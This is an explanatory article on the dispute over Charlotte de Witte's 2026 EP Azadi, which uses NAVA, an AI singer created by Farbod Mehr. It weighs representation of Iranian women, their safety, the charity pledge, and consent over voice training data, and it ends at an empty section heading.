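# Charlotte de Witte, the AI singer NAVA and the dispute over the EP Azadi

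## The record, the AI singer and the reaction

*Azadi* is a three-track techno EP by the Belgian DJ and producer Charlotte de Witte, who released it on her own label, KNTXT, on 5 November 2026. The vocalist on all three tracks is NAVA, an AI singer. An AI singer is a named character with a voice, and usually a face, that AI software produces or alters. Farbod Mehr, a London-based artist born in Iran, created NAVA to represent Iranian women, whom the authorities ban from singing solo in public.

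De Witte's choice of NAVA started an argument among her listeners. Some welcomed NAVA because she already meant something to many Iranians. Others asked why de Witte had not hired a living Iranian woman, or objected to an AI voice whatever cause it served. The argument raises broader questions about what a woman risks by singing in Iran, how software learns to sing and from whose recordings, whether listeners can tell an AI voice from a human one, and what happens to the vocalists who would otherwise have got the work.

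### De Witte and the EP

De Witte was born in Ghent and has been DJing for more than fifteen years. She founded KNTXT, a label and event platform, according to her festival biography, Sónar Istanbul's *Charlotte de Witte*. She released 25 EPs before her self-titled first album came out in November 2025, as reported in Skiddle's *Charlotte de Witte releases self-titled debut album* (2025).

Charlotte de Witte has repeatedly been voted the top techno DJ in the polls of DJ Mag, a British dance-music magazine whose annual Top 100 is a public vote. She won for the fifth year running in 2024, When We Dip (2024) reported. Dvox Mag's *Charlotte de Witte drops her long-awaited self-titled LP on her KNTXT imprint* reports a sixth win in 2025, when she also placed ninth among DJs of every style. Johan schrijft's *Techno dj Charlotte de Witte zet zich in voor lot Iraanse vrouwen* (2026), an article by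 the freelance journalist Johan Peters on his own site, reports a seventh in 2026. A public vote measures the size and enthusiasm of a DJ's following, not critical esteem. Her following matters to this dispute because few people in techno could put an AI singer in front of a bigger crowd.

De Witte had worked with human singers before *Azadi*. Her EP of autumn 2024 features Marion Di Napoli, a French singer, DJ and producer. "I fell in love with Marion's voice years ago," de Witte told When We Dip. Lisa Gerrard, the Australian singer of Dead Can Dance, is among the guests on the album. On the EP *Amor*, released earlier in 2026, the Brazilian vocalist CERES sings all three tracks in Portuguese, according to Dvox Mag's *Charlotte de Witte unveils new EP ‘Amor’ on KNTXT*. *Azadi* also has three tracks with one female voice throughout, but uses the character NAVA in place of CERES. Anyone who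 asked why de Witte had not booked a real singer could therefore point to *Amor*, which she had released only a few months before.

The title is Persian for "freedom", a loaded word for Iranian listeners because it ends the slogan "Zan, Zendegi, Azadi", the rallying cry of the protests that began in 2022. Iranian musicians AIDA and Nesa Azadikhah translate the slogan as "Woman, Life, Freedom" in the statement for their charity compilation, quoted in The Ransom Note's *Iranian artists AIDA and Nesa Azadikhah release non-profit compilation, ‘Women, Life, Freedom’*. The second track, "Omid", means "hope". The same word ends the name of a well-known patriotic song, which is translated in the title of Iran Dossier's *Iran, O House of Hope* (2025). The third track has an English name, "Tales of the Desert".

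De Witte was open about using AI. The publicity picture shows her standing behind NAVA, and her Facebook announcement, which Johan schrijft quotes, is largely about who NAVA is and why she cannot be arrested. Critics objected to *Azadi* knowing from the start that the singer was AI-generated, whereas in some other cases listeners learned this only after they had come to like the voice. De Witte also pledged the proceeds to Femena, an organisation that supports women human rights defenders.

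### NAVA before the record

NAVA, whose name also appears as Nava and Nava null, was famous among Iranians months before most techno fans had heard of her. Mehr almost certainly created her in 2025, although Peters, writing in November 2026, dates her creation to the beginning of that year. In March 2026 Mehr told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that the character had gained more than half a million followers in five months, so she must have existed by October 2025. The newspaper also reported that she had appeared as a hologram "last year" at a Dubai concert by the Iranian rapper Mehrad Hidden. The later date may have arisen because her best-known song spread and the international press noticed her in early 2026.

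NAVA has a black bob, pale skin, blue eyes and high cheekbones. The National reported that Mehr generated her face from three kinds of picture: archival portraits of women from the Qajar era (the dynasty that ruled Iran from the late eighteenth century until 1925), the faces of women who followed him on Instagram, and images of women in Iranian art. He calls the result "a collective portrait". The phrase matters to the later argument because it presents NAVA as made from Iranian women as well as being about them. Mehr's account of the face gives that claim some support, but the newspaper does not describe how he made the voice, which is the part of her that de Witte's listeners hear.

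On social media, NAVA is a character who walks around London and travels. Mehr describes her differently to different audiences. To Iranians he presents her as the "voice of the times we are experiencing". On LinkedIn he wrote in more commercial terms: "The models are free. The tools are everywhere." He added that taste is rare. He has also said that people are wrong to think of AI influencers as a future trend, because that future has already happened. The two views are compatible, but readers who first met Mehr through his commercial statements would approach *Azadi* differently from those who first saw how he presents NAVA to Iranians.

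NAVA owes most of her fame to one song. In an Instagram video that had passed 13 million views by mid-March 2026, she sings verses by Aref Qazvini, a revolutionary poet of the early twentieth century. The song is called "Az Khoone Javanan-e Vatan" ("From the blood of the youth of the homeland"), or "Javanan-e Vatan" for short. It dates from the aftermath of Iran's Constitutional Revolution of 1906 and mourns the people who died in it, opening with an image of tulips growing from their blood. Mohammad-Reza Shajarian, a celebrated classical singer, recorded a version in 1979, the year of the Islamic revolution. According to The National, Parastoo Ahmadi sang it in 2022 and again at a 2024 concert for which the authorities arrested her.

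Mehr thus gave his character a song that Iranians already knew and associated with resistance. The musical setting was less traditional. eWeek's *AI Singer Nava Becomes a Symbol of Resistance for Iranians* (2026) describes a melody that mixes classical Iranian elements with contemporary French folk. The timing also helped a good deal, because the video spread while Iran was living through a crackdown on protesters and American and Israeli strikes. The Instagram comments that The National quotes are about the song and do not mention the singer. One user called it "a historical anthem of freedom", and another remarked on how well it suited the nation. It is hard to know how many of the 13 million views were due to NAVA herself and how many any striking new version of the song would have drawn that month.

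The figures of half a million followers and an average of more than 30 million views a month are Mehr's own, and one person can account for many views. eWeek, relaying The Guardian, reported that over 70% of the song's audience was inside Iran, but did not explain how anyone had measured this. The share is surprisingly high for a period when Iran was under an internet blackout. Even if the true share were much lower, NAVA would have had a large Iranian audience before de Witte used her, which counts against any suggestion that a European DJ invented an Iranian symbol for European clubs.

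By spring Mehr was taking NAVA further offline, with hologram appearances booked in Washington and Toronto for April, according to eWeek's summary of a Guardian report. NAVA was not the only AI singer with an Iranian identity. Official cultural channels in Iran had promoted their own, Avin, at the 41st Fajr International Music Festival. The state can evidently use an AI singer as readily as its opponents can, and NAVA's politics come from Mehr's choice of words and songs.

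A human singer and songwriter is also called NAVA, but she is unrelated to Mehr's character. According to her biography in Linecheck's *NAVA*, she was born in Tehran, now lives in Italy, combines Persian material with electronic music and plays dark techno sets. Anyone searching for the voice on *Azadi* may well find her first. She also happens to be close to the kind of singer some of de Witte's critics had in mind.

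### The reaction

The complaints began before the record was out. DJ Mag announced the EP in a news item about its "AI vocalist", and by 3 November, two days before the release, Peters had cited that item in reporting that fans disagreed. According to Johan schrijft, most of the criticism concerned the use of AI as such. One commenter asked why there was no human Iranian singer. Another said that an AI-generated voice sounded unfeeling and cut off from reality. Defenders replied that NAVA matters to many people in Iran and elsewhere. Peters saw some merit in both views.

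Hardly anyone outside de Witte's circle can have heard the finished EP by that date. The commenters were responding to an announcement, perhaps a preview, and their existing views on AI in music, so these early comments are poor evidence of how people received the music. Their objections are no weaker for that, since the question of whom to hire doesn't depend on how the tracks turned out. Peters quotes de Witte's Facebook statement and reports no answer from her or Mehr to the critics.

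The EP came out on 5 November. Twelve days later, the dispute reached a general audience through Euronews' *Computer love or hate* (2026), by Cinzia Rizzi. According to the headline, the collaboration "divides techno fans", but the summary below it is milder: the choice "has not gone down well with some of her fans". The summary of the Italian version, *Charlotte de Witte e l’IA* (2026), which went online two minutes earlier, is milder still and amounts to "not everyone liked it". In the Spanish version, which is stronger, de Witte divides the techno scene as a whole. Euronews published the story in thirteen languages, including Persian, so much of the international coverage that appears in a search for the controversy is the same article.

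The online comments cannot show how many people were on each side, although "divides" suggests two camps of some size. People who comment on a news item are those who feel strongly enough to do so, and Peters gives no count of them, only two critical remarks and a general description of the other side. Critics might be half of de Witte's audience or a few per cent of it. A poll of her fans could settle the matter, and a marked fall in streams or ticket sales would at least be a hint. The comments do show that the disagreement was real and public, and that it started as soon as people learned that the singer was an AI.

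On 18 November, the day after the Euronews story, the Brazilian festival Universo Paralello added De Witte to a bill with Alok and Vintage Culture, according to Billboard Brasil's *Universo Paralello 2026 anuncia Charlotte de Witte; detalhes* (2026). Festivals usually book artists well before announcing them, so the announcement shows little about the effect of the dispute, except that the organisers did not consider it a reason to delay the news.

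The 13 million views in March and the complaints in November probably came from different people, so the contrast doesn't necessarily mean that opinion had turned against NAVA. The March audience for NAVA's performance of a revolutionary anthem was mostly in Iran, according to the reported figures. The November commenters were readers of a British dance-music magazine, and many were presumably hearing NAVA for the first time, as the guest on a record by a DJ they already followed.

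## The case for using NAVA

De Witte herself made much of the case for using NAVA in a Facebook statement, which Johan schrijft quotes. She wrote that NAVA represents Iranian women whom the authorities ban from performing, and added, "Unlike others, she can not get arrested for using her voice." She called the tracks "a small act of resistance" and a reminder that silenced, displaced or oppressed people have stories that deserve to be heard.

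Three arguments for using NAVA come from de Witte's statement and the pledge to give the proceeds to charity: that an AI singer is safe, that NAVA represents Iranian women, and that the record does some good. An obvious fourth argument for a techno producer is that electronic music has always used machine voices, but de Witte doesn't make it in her statement. A listener can accept any one of these arguments without accepting the others.

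### Safety

A woman who sings solo in public in Iran risks arrest. The police cannot arrest NAVA, a character made with software, and Mehr lives in London. A producer can therefore use a woman's voice in Persian on a political record without exposing any singer to punishment.

In June 2026 a court sentenced Parastoo Ahmadi to 74 lashes over her performance of the song that made NAVA famous. According to HRF (2026), a human rights group, the court also sentenced eight members of her band and production team. De Witte's point is that NAVA, as an AI singer, can't be punished for performing the same verses.

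Peters gives another reason in his article for Johan schrijft. He doubts Iran's rulers would be pleased to see an Iranian singer raising money for Femena. This is plausible. In August 2026 Femena reported a 15-year sentence for the photojournalist Yalda Moaiery, whom prosecutors had accused of furthering Israeli and American interests, and said the case was part of a growing use of a new espionage law against civil society. But de Witte chose the charity. She could have found a singer first and then agreed on a cause the singer felt able to support, so the extra danger from the donation is a weak reason for using an AI singer.

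The argument also holds only if the alternative to NAVA was a woman whom the Iranian police could arrest. Many Iranian singers live abroad. Faravaz Farvardin, whom the authorities arrested in Tehran in 2016 for singing in public, later claimed asylum in Berlin. She released her debut album there, also called *Azadi*, and performed it at a sold-out show at the club SO36, according to The Berliner's *Raising their Voices*. De Witte could have asked her, or another Iranian singer living abroad, without putting the singer at risk of prison in Iran.

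A defender can reply that exile is only partly safe. In Global Voices' *Portraits of exile* (2024), Faravaz compares temporarily losing an online account to someone closing her office, and she still fears that mass reporting or bot attacks could destroy her public presence. She also faced insults after joining a 2022 demonstration in Cologne topless. Singing on a techno star's record would bring a singer more attention, including more hostility. Still, Faravaz sings political songs under her own name and presumably knows the risks better than de Witte does. The reply would be much stronger if singers in exile had turned de Witte down out of fear, but her statement, as Johan schrijft quotes it, does not mention approaching any.

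Some women have taken public risks from inside Iran too. Nesa Azadikhah, whom When We Dip described in 2023 as a DJ and producer based in Tehran, helped put together the charity compilation *Women, Life, Freedom*. She is only a partial counterexample, because the ban at issue is on solo singing and she worked on the compilation before the crackdown of January 2026.

De Witte's phrase "a small act of resistance" is awkward because people usually admire resistance for the risk it involves, and neither she nor NAVA risks trial in an Iranian court. But she did say "small", and a song can help people who resist even if its makers are in no danger.

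### Representation

In a social media post quoted by The National, Mehr told his followers that NAVA was "a collective portrait", "made by you, shaped by history, reborn through art." He also told The Guardian, according to eWeek, that people wanted to see themselves represented in the character.

On this view, de Witte brought a larger audience to a figure whom Iranians had already taken up as their own, rather than replacing Iranian women with a machine. The argument holds only if Iranian women recognise themselves in NAVA, are content for her to represent them, and feel about her on a Belgian techno record as they did when she sang a revolutionary anthem.

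NAVA's success in Iran before the EP is decent evidence of recognition but weaker evidence of consent. The published audience figures do not separate women from men, and a person can love a song without wanting its singer to represent her. The case for using NAVA on the EP depends a good deal on who wrote the lyrics. Iranians already knew the words of the anthem. In her statement, de Witte promises the stories of silenced people but does not name a writer. If an Iranian woman wrote the lyrics, NAVA would be telling somebody's story in the sense that de Witte intended. That claim would be much weaker if Mehr wrote them or generated them with a language model.

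The obvious problem is that Mehr decides what NAVA sings and with whom she records, even though Mehr's followers supplied some of the faces. The women in the Qajar portraits died long ago and could not consent. Some of the people NAVA is meant to represent are also unhappy with the arrangement. tportal's *Željela je dati glas ženama u Iranu, pa odabrala AI pjevačicu* (2026), a Croatian news report, reports that Iranian musicians were among those who asked why de Witte had not used a real singer.

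A defender might answer that symbols rarely come with the consent of the people they stand for. Marianne, the female symbol of the French Republic, dates from the 1790s, and the National Convention that put her on the state seal in 1792 had no women members. The comparison is fair, but it also shows what worries the critics, because a woman symbolised the republic's freedom for about a century and a half before French women got the vote in 1944. Unlike Marianne on a coin, NAVA also fills a role that a woman could have had, as the vocalist on a commercial record.

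Her popularity among Iranians still matters. If many Iranian women said they were glad to hear NAVA on *Azadi*, a European fan who objected on their behalf would have little standing to overrule them. A survey of Iranian women listeners, or even a good set of interviews, would be better evidence about representation than Mehr's view counts.

### The money and the audience

The record's results could also justify it. De Witte promised all the proceeds to Femena, and her fame draws techno listeners' attention to the situation of Iranian women. If the money and attention do enough good, they may outweigh whatever is wrong with using an AI voice.

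Femena is a serious choice of beneficiary. According to Femena's *About Us*, it was founded in August 2017 and supports women human rights defenders, their organisations and feminist movements in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia, especially where governments leave little room for independent groups. It publishes research, brings activists together for training and helps them put their case at the United Nations. It also runs a centre, described in Femena's *Yara WHRD Center*, where defenders learn about security and coping with the strain of the work.

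Femena knows Iran well. Sussan Tahmasebi, its co-founder and executive director, worked on women's rights there from 1999 to 2011 (Femena, *Sussan Tahmasebi*). By the end of June 2026 the organisation had published five reports on women arrested over the January protests. *Spreading The Echo* (2026), a campaign page of the international coalition WHRDIC, also lists Femena as a co-sponsor of a campaign to free 30 imprisoned women human rights defenders around the world. None of this work is specifically for musicians, so the donation may well help an activist in prison but is unlikely to pay for an Iranian singer's studio time.

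Femena appears to have made no public comment on *Azadi*. Femena's statement *Justice for Women. End Impunity* (2026), issued 18 days after the release, concerns violence against women across the region and governments' failure to punish it. Femena's silence could have many explanations. For example, a small organisation may not advertise a donation that has yet to arrive.

Neither de Witte nor Femena appears to have published a sum, but it is early to expect one because streaming royalties take months to reach a label. The amount may be modest. Streaming services pay rights holders very roughly $3 to $5 per thousand plays, so a million plays would bring in about $3,000 to $5,000. Downloads would add to this. De Witte's pledge doesn't specify whether "proceeds" means all the income or what remains after costs, or whether Mehr takes a share first. Big-name DJs earn most of their money from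 performing, and the pledge as reported covers the EP but not the fees for shows where she plays it.

The attention is easier to see. Euronews filed its story under "Women's rights" and "Iran" as well as "Techno", and its summary mentions the ban on women performing. Readers who clicked because of the quarrel about AI at least learned that the ban exists. It is unknown how many of them did anything about it.

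Even if the donation turns out to be large, it is an argument for a charity record with any singer, so it does not by itself justify using an AI one. De Witte could have made three tracks with an Iranian woman in exile, given Femena the same share and described the same ban in the announcement. Other musicians have raised money in this way. *Nesa Azadikhah to release new EP fundraising for women prisoners in Iran* (Ross, 2025) reports that half the takings from Azadikhah's EP *My World*, due out in January 2025, were to go to women prisoners in Iran and their families. The earlier compilation, with 12 tracks by Iranian women, also raised money for charity, and XLR8R's *AIDA and Nesa Azadikhah Spotlight Iran's Female Producers with V/A Compilation* lists drawing attention to the musicians' talent as another of its aims. *Azadi* cannot do that for a vocalist, since it has no Iranian woman to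 make better known.

To close the gap, a defender has to show that NAVA raised more money for Femena than a human singer would have. That is possible, because she has her own following and a dispute over a human guest vocalist would be unlikely to have reached a general news site. De Witte can test this by comparing the EP's earnings with those of *Amor*, which has a human vocalist. If *Azadi* earned far more than *Amor* over the same number of months, NAVA would plausibly be part of the reason, although the charity appeal and the publicity about Iran would have helped too. If the two earned about the same, the AI voice probably added little for Femena.

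### Machine voices in electronic music

Techno artists can defend new technology by pointing to their genre's history. The producer Reinier Zonneveld did so when he explained to MusicRadar why he performs alongside an AI system modelled on his own playing, saying that techno "has always been really forward-thinking" (*To my knowledge no one else has tried a project like this*). The same argument for NAVA is that electronic music has used artificial voices for decades, audiences came to love them, and an AI singer is the next step. This argument works only if the older machines resemble NAVA in the ways that critics object to.

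Synthetic singing is older than techno. In 1961 John Kelly and Carol Lochbaum at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, programmed an IBM computer to sing "Daisy Bell". Their program simulated how sound passes through a human throat and mouth. It did not learn from recordings of singers, so no vocalist could say that it had copied her.

Kraftwerk, the German group whom many of the first techno producers admired, used a vocoder on "The Robots" in 1978. A vocoder splits a person's speech into frequency bands, measures how the loudness of each band changes, and imposes the same pattern on a synthesizer's tone. The words and timing come from the speaker, while the synthesizer supplies the pitch and the metallic sound. The machine sound was central to "The Robots", in which the group jokingly posed as robots. They were disguising their own voices, so they did not need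 anyone else's permission, and they did not claim to speak for other people.

Hatsune Miku looks much more like NAVA. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media released her in 2007 as singing software built on Yamaha's Vocaloid system, with a cartoon teenager on the box. A user enters a melody and lyrics, and the program performs them by joining fragments of recorded singing. Fans wrote a huge number of songs for Miku, and crowds pay to see her projected on a stage, which shows that an audience can care about a singer who does not exist.

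But Crypton hired and credited an actress, Saki Fujita, for Miku's voice, and she knew what she was recording and why. The press coverage of NAVA does not identify any equivalent person. The phrase "made by you" arguably fits Miku better too, since anyone who buys the software can decide what she sings.

De Witte is not the first DJ to make a record with an AI singer. In 2023 the German DJ Alle Farben released "Dominoes" with Noonoouri, a digital character. Fong and Lam, in *Exploring Audience Perceptions and Cultural Influences*, treat Noonoouri as a case of an AI-generated singer in European pop. But this precedent is recent and comes from the same wave of technology, so it cannot settle whether the technology is fair to singers.

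The history answers the complaint that an artificial voice has no place in serious electronic music, but not the complaint about whose recordings were used to make the voice. Zonneveld himself called it understandable that people fear applications that generate work "based on other people's work". Mehr could meet that complaint by naming the person behind NAVA's voice, if there is one, or by showing that the singers whose recordings trained the software had agreed and been paid. The comparison with Miku would then be a good one, although Fujita was not lending her voice to a character meant to represent women whom a government forbids to sing.

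## The case against using NAVA

The commenter who asked why de Witte had not used a human Iranian singer was mainly complaining about who got the job, although Johan schrijft groups that question with objections to AI as such. If de Witte had replaced CERES with an AI singer on *Amor*, which has nothing to do with Iran, people who dislike AI voices on principle would have objected just as much, but people who want Iranian women to be heard would have had no special reason to. If she had hired a Belgian woman instead of using NAVA to sing *Azadi* in Persian, fans could still have asked why no Iranian woman was singing.

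### Why no Iranian woman sang

De Witte gave the vocals on all three tracks to an AI character that a man had designed. The record protests against the silencing of women, but as far as anyone has said, no woman sings on it. Critics can object that de Witte could have let an Iranian singer reach a very large audience and didn't, even if they don't think she harmed Iranian singers as their government does.

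This complaint is stronger because suitable singers exist. The closest match is a human musician also called Nava, who works in Milan. Nava is a Persian word for "melody", so the shared name is probably a coincidence. Her electronic music already deals with the subject of *Azadi*. Linecheck describes her 2023 EP *N130A* as five tracks about her fight for freedom, connected by the theme of the women-led uprising in Iran. Her debut album, *GABBEH*, includes recordings that people sent her from protests there. One track, "Fire", made with the British producer Loraine James, depicts the streets of Tehran during those protests. The Line of Best Fit quotes her as saying that writing it was "the only way to heal my aching homesick heart from afar".

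The publicity for *GABBEH* also resembles de Witte's own. Prescription Music PR's *NAVA releases her debut album ‘GABBEH’ on Oyez!* describes the album as "amplifying the voices of women in Iran" and adds that the singer cannot go home because she has spoken publicly in support of their rights. The singer might also have welcomed the work. She told Glamcult that the hardest thing in the music industry was finding gigs in line with her vision, and that she had few prospects after her next show.

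De Witte could also have chosen Golazin Ardestani, who performs as Gola. Ardestani left Iran in 2011 and founded her own label in 2018. According to Index on Censorship's *Golazin Ardestani* (2024), she promised herself on the day she left that "my music would carry the voices of those who can't be heard", which is almost exactly what de Witte hopes NAVA will do.

Faravaz, whose debut album is also called Azadi, first came to Germany in 2018 to sing at the Female Voice of Iran festival. A producer looking for Iranian women singers in Europe could have started with that festival's line-ups. Since settling in Berlin, Faravaz has campaigned for Iranian women's right to sing. She and Justina, an Iranian rapper in exile, recorded "Fatva", a song about the religious rules they blame for the ban.

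Faravaz's account in Global Voices helps explain why an invitation from de Witte would have mattered. People in Iran kept asking her why she didn't leave, assuming that a female singer would have every opportunity abroad, which she calls "just a myth". An exiled singer can work within the Iranian community, which in her experience is often more misogynistic than Iran, or she can try to enter a foreign scene whose language she may not know. A techno record with Persian vocals would have given such a singer a way into that scene in her own language.

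All of these women might have said no. Some may dislike de Witte's kind of techno, and others may worry about relatives in Iran or about being able to visit. The British-Iranian artist Farrah, whom DMY quotes, avoided politics in interviews for years because people had warned her that she could be in serious danger if she went back to Iran. In September 2022 she decided that "my silence is over forever". Fear evidently keeps some singers quiet even outside Iran, but a producer can't tell which ones without asking.

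### Speaking for Iranian women

De Witte could still have been right to make a record about Iranian women without any of them taking part. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) argues that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean to an audience and how readily they believe her. A well-meaning outsider who speaks for less privileged people can therefore reinforce the habit of listening to outsiders rather than to them. But Alcoff rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, because it would give the privileged an excuse to do nothing about injustice and deprive some groups of allies they need. She wants people to question their urge to speak, consider how their own position shapes the message, remain answerable for it, and examine its effects.

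One of her examples is much like *Azadi*. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her work was disempowering Native authors. Cameron agreed. The writers' objection applied even if her books were sincere and well researched, because publishers and readers have only so much room for such stories and Cameron was taking up some of it.

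Alcoff's criteria suggest that speaking for a group helps when its members cannot reach the audience themselves, and when it makes it easier for them to be heard later. It displaces them when someone else takes the place of members who are ready to address the same audience. By this standard, NAVA's anthem video is easier to defend than the EP. The video reached people inside Iran, where a woman risked arrest for singing the same verses, and Instagram has room for any number of versions. *Azadi* had room for few vocalists, and the human Nava or Gola could legally have sung to de Witte's European audience.

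A human singer can also argue with the people who hire her. At a 2023 concert in Canada in support of the Woman, Life, Freedom movement, the male Iranian organisers told Gola not to perform "Khodavande Shoma" ("Your God") because they thought it attacked people's religion. She said she would sing it or not sing at all, and they relented, according to Index on Censorship. NAVA cannot refuse a lyric or tell Mehr or de Witte if they have misjudged what Iranian women would want to say. They could have asked Iranian women for advice, but de Witte's announcement does not mention that they did.

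Romanians had a similar argument a few months earlier about Lolita Cercel, an AI singer inspired by poems about the Roma community, whose songs about people on the margins of society drew millions of views. DW's *Virtual Romanian singer goes viral but sparks criticism* (2026) reports that critics accused her creator of making money from a marginalised group's troubles without involving its members. De Witte pledged the proceeds to Femena, so the complaint about involvement applies to *Azadi* more than the complaint about money does. Mehr was born in Iran and drew on women's faces for NAVA's appearance, but neither he nor de Witte appears to have named an Iranian woman who worked on the music.

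The opinions of Iranian women should count most here, but very little evidence of them has been published. The National quotes Instagram users who admire NAVA's anthem, but does not say whether they are men or women. The Iranian musicians who criticised the EP have more to lose from AI singers than other people do, so their view may not be typical. AIDA and Azadikhah come closest to stating what women in their field want. In the notes to their compilation, quoted by The Ransom Note, they dream of women being able to "openly and safely practice, grow, and shine within arts, especially electronic music". They wrote this before NAVA existed, and a woman could share their hope and still enjoy NAVA's songs, but an AI singer does not give any woman practice or a career.

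De Witte's supporters stress NAVA's importance to many Iranians. That is a reason to include NAVA, but hardly a reason to leave out a human singer, since de Witte could have recorded a duet between the two.

A better reply is that de Witte may never have been looking for a singer. Perhaps she admired NAVA and built the EP around her. In that case, without NAVA there would have been no record about Iran, so no Iranian singer lost a job, and Femena would have missed out on a donation. De Witte could make this defence much stronger by explaining how the collaboration began.

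A human singer does not have to represent all Iranian women. Supporters of NAVA can argue that any one exile is a poor representative of millions, and that a composite character avoids having to choose one. Faravaz, for example, was heavily attacked for her song "Mullah", which has sexual lyrics about a cleric, and plenty of Iranian women might not want her as their spokeswoman. But Parastoo Ahmadi opened her 2024 concert by introducing herself as "a girl who wants to sing for the people I love", in the translation in beehype's *Parastoo Ahmadi*. She spoke for herself, and the video still moved a very large audience.

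### Objections to any AI voice

A listener who rejects all AI voices would still object to NAVA if an Iranian woman had created her. Listening tests can check part of the complaint that an AI voice sounds unfeeling, but the commenter who made it may also have been thinking about where a song comes from.

HAAi (Teneil Throssell), an Australian DJ and producer in London, has put this second idea well. Her album *HUMANiSE*, released in October 2025, is partly a reaction to the spread of AI in music. "The most human thing you can do is tell your own story," she says in *HAAi*, an interview by Felicity Martin. The album's title comes from Humanize, a plug-in that makes a voice sound more human. She found it during a studio session with the producer Jon Hopkins and thought it was "wack" that such a function existed. If HAAi is right, people value a vocal partly because somebody has lived through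 what it describes. The AI singer has no home, so however convincing it sounds, it can't draw on the homesickness that the human Nava felt when she wrote "Fire".

This fairly describes some songs, but singers often perform other people's experiences. Shajarian was born more than thirty years after the Constitutional Revolution and could still mourn its dead. Many club vocals also contain little story. HAAi's own track "Hey!", which she dedicates to human connection on the dance floor, repeats the words "can't live without you", according to Arcana's *New music* (2025). The objection is stronger against *Azadi* than against most techno because de Witte promised the stories of silenced people.

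Critics also object that AI voices depend on other singers' recordings, which companies may have used without permission. In February 2026 a coalition of artist representatives published an open letter against Suno, a text-to-song generator. They argued that AI output "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists" whose music it derives from (Amira Waworuntu, 2026, *Industry figures address AI-generated music in Say No to Suno open letter*). In June the Association for Electronic Music (AFEM), the genre's trade body, signed a joint statement by artists' managers and others. AFEM (2026) summarises the statement as opposing any use of an artist's voice, performance or likeness without meaningful consent.

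Mehr does not appear to have said which software he used, so people outside the project can't tell whether NAVA meets that standard. But software that sings well in Persian has presumably learned from people singing in Persian, and since the voice is female, many of them were probably women. Singers whom the Iranian state silenced or drove abroad may therefore have helped train the voice that represents them, without being asked or paid. SZA, the American R&B singer, made a similar complaint about AI and Black musicians in June 2026. *SZA Slams Musicians Using AI* (Conor Lochrie, 2026) reports that she alleged the producer Diplo wanted to train Suno on "the best and brightest black minds of writers and producers". Both complaints express the worry that other people benefit from music supplied by a group with little power.

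Consent would remove this objection, as it does for Hatsune Miku. The composer Holly Herndon trained a model on her own voice and used it to explore new vocal techniques. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) contrasts her work with less thoughtful uses of AI.

Some critics fear that other producers will follow de Witte's example. According to MusicRadar, Diplo has already said, "I don't need anybody to sing the song anymore." He finds AI vocals better than what he could get from the best singers. De Witte could do more than Diplo to make the practice respectable, because she has offered a humanitarian reason for it. A producer who only wanted a cheap vocal could then cite *Azadi* as a precedent.

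In April 2026 the American house producer John Summit said that he had used no AI on his forthcoming album and proposed labelling human-made music on streaming services instead, much as food is labelled "organic", according to We Rave You's *John Summit* (2026). The Canadian group Black Tiger Sex Machine have criticised AI artwork, warning that its use will be hard to stop if musicians continue without rules to protect human artists. Their objection would also apply to the publicity picture for *Azadi*.

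All these musicians were speaking before *Azadi* came out, and others in dance music are more relaxed about AI. EDM House Network's *The AI Music Debate* quotes Alan Walker's view that AI should be "a tool and not a weapon" and reports that Steve Aoki uses it for lyric ideas. HAAi doesn't make music with AI but is happy to use ChatGPT to organise her work. MusicRadar has reported that electronic artists at all levels use AI tools and don't like to talk about it.

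De Witte's supporters can therefore say that she did not start the practice and was more honest about it than most. They have a point, since her openness allowed fans to object before the release. But a producer who uses AI to clean up a recording still needs a singer, so the widespread use of AI tools does not show that AI singers are common. A single EP also does not show that de Witte has given up on human vocalists, whom she was still booking earlier in 2026. If her next few records all have AI singers, the fear will look much better founded.

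### A disguised singer

De Witte could have hired an Iranian woman and kept her identity secret. The woman would have recorded the vocals, and voice conversion software would have changed the sound of her voice while preserving her tune, words and timing. KNTXT would have paid her and credited an anonymous singer. NAVA could still have been the public face of the record.

Such an arrangement would meet most of the first objection. An Iranian woman would do the singing, earn the fee and be able to refuse a line she disliked. The disguise could help a singer abroad as well as one in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a relative who insisted on anonymity, reported that two of the nine people the court sentenced in the Ahmadi case were outside the country at the time. The disguise would not make her safe, because the original recording and the payment would leave traces and somebody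 might recognise her phrasing.

An anonymous singer would also miss out on the fame. For Gola or the human Nava, who already perform openly, an anonymous credit on *Azadi* would be worth far less than a named one. Fans would have to take de Witte's word that the singer existed, although an organisation such as Femena could perhaps confirm it without giving her name.

Altering a real woman's voice with AI would only partly satisfy people who object to every AI voice. They would hear a real performance, so their complaint that the voice is detached from life would lose much of its force. But the conversion model would still have learned from recordings, and the new voice might resemble that of somebody who had never agreed to it. In 2025 the dance track "I Run", by the act HAVEN, went viral with vocals that Suno had altered so that they sounded like the British singer Jorja Smith. Her label,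 FAMM, called creators "collateral damage" in the AI race and demanded clear labelling, according to Complete Music Update's *“Creators are collateral damage” in AI race says Jorja Smith’s label*. De Witte could avoid that problem by using the voice of someone who had consented and by telling listeners that it had been altered.

Even then, the same kind of technology can help a producer work without a singer. The Music Network describes a video in which the producer Fawaz uses Suno to turn what he calls his terrible singing into a polished commercial vocal. Its reporter doubted that this would reassure anyone worried about human artistry. De Witte could instead disguise a singer with an ordinary pitch shifter, which needs no training data. That would satisfy almost everyone who objects to AI, but it would protect the singer less because a simple pitch shift is often easy to reverse.

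A woman whose identity is kept secret may already sing as NAVA. De Witte's remark that NAVA cannot be arrested suggests otherwise, although it would be true of the character in either case. If there is such a singer and she is willing, Mehr could say that she exists without identifying her, and much of the criticism about the absence of an Iranian woman would no longer apply.

De Witte could still release a version with a named Iranian singer. After streaming services removed "I Run", HAVEN rereleased it with vocals by a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon. The new version reached number nine in the UK singles chart, according to Music Is To Blame's *Ayo Technology* (2026). Remixes and alternative versions are routine in dance music, so de Witte could release one without withdrawing the original.

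## What Iranian women risk by singing, and what an AI singer changes

De Witte pointed out that nobody can arrest NAVA. Iranian police do arrest women for singing, although no Iranian law names it as an offence. Officials enforce the ban through permits, travel restrictions and broad charges such as offending public decency, so a singer often can't tell in advance what consequences a performance will bring.

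### How the ban works

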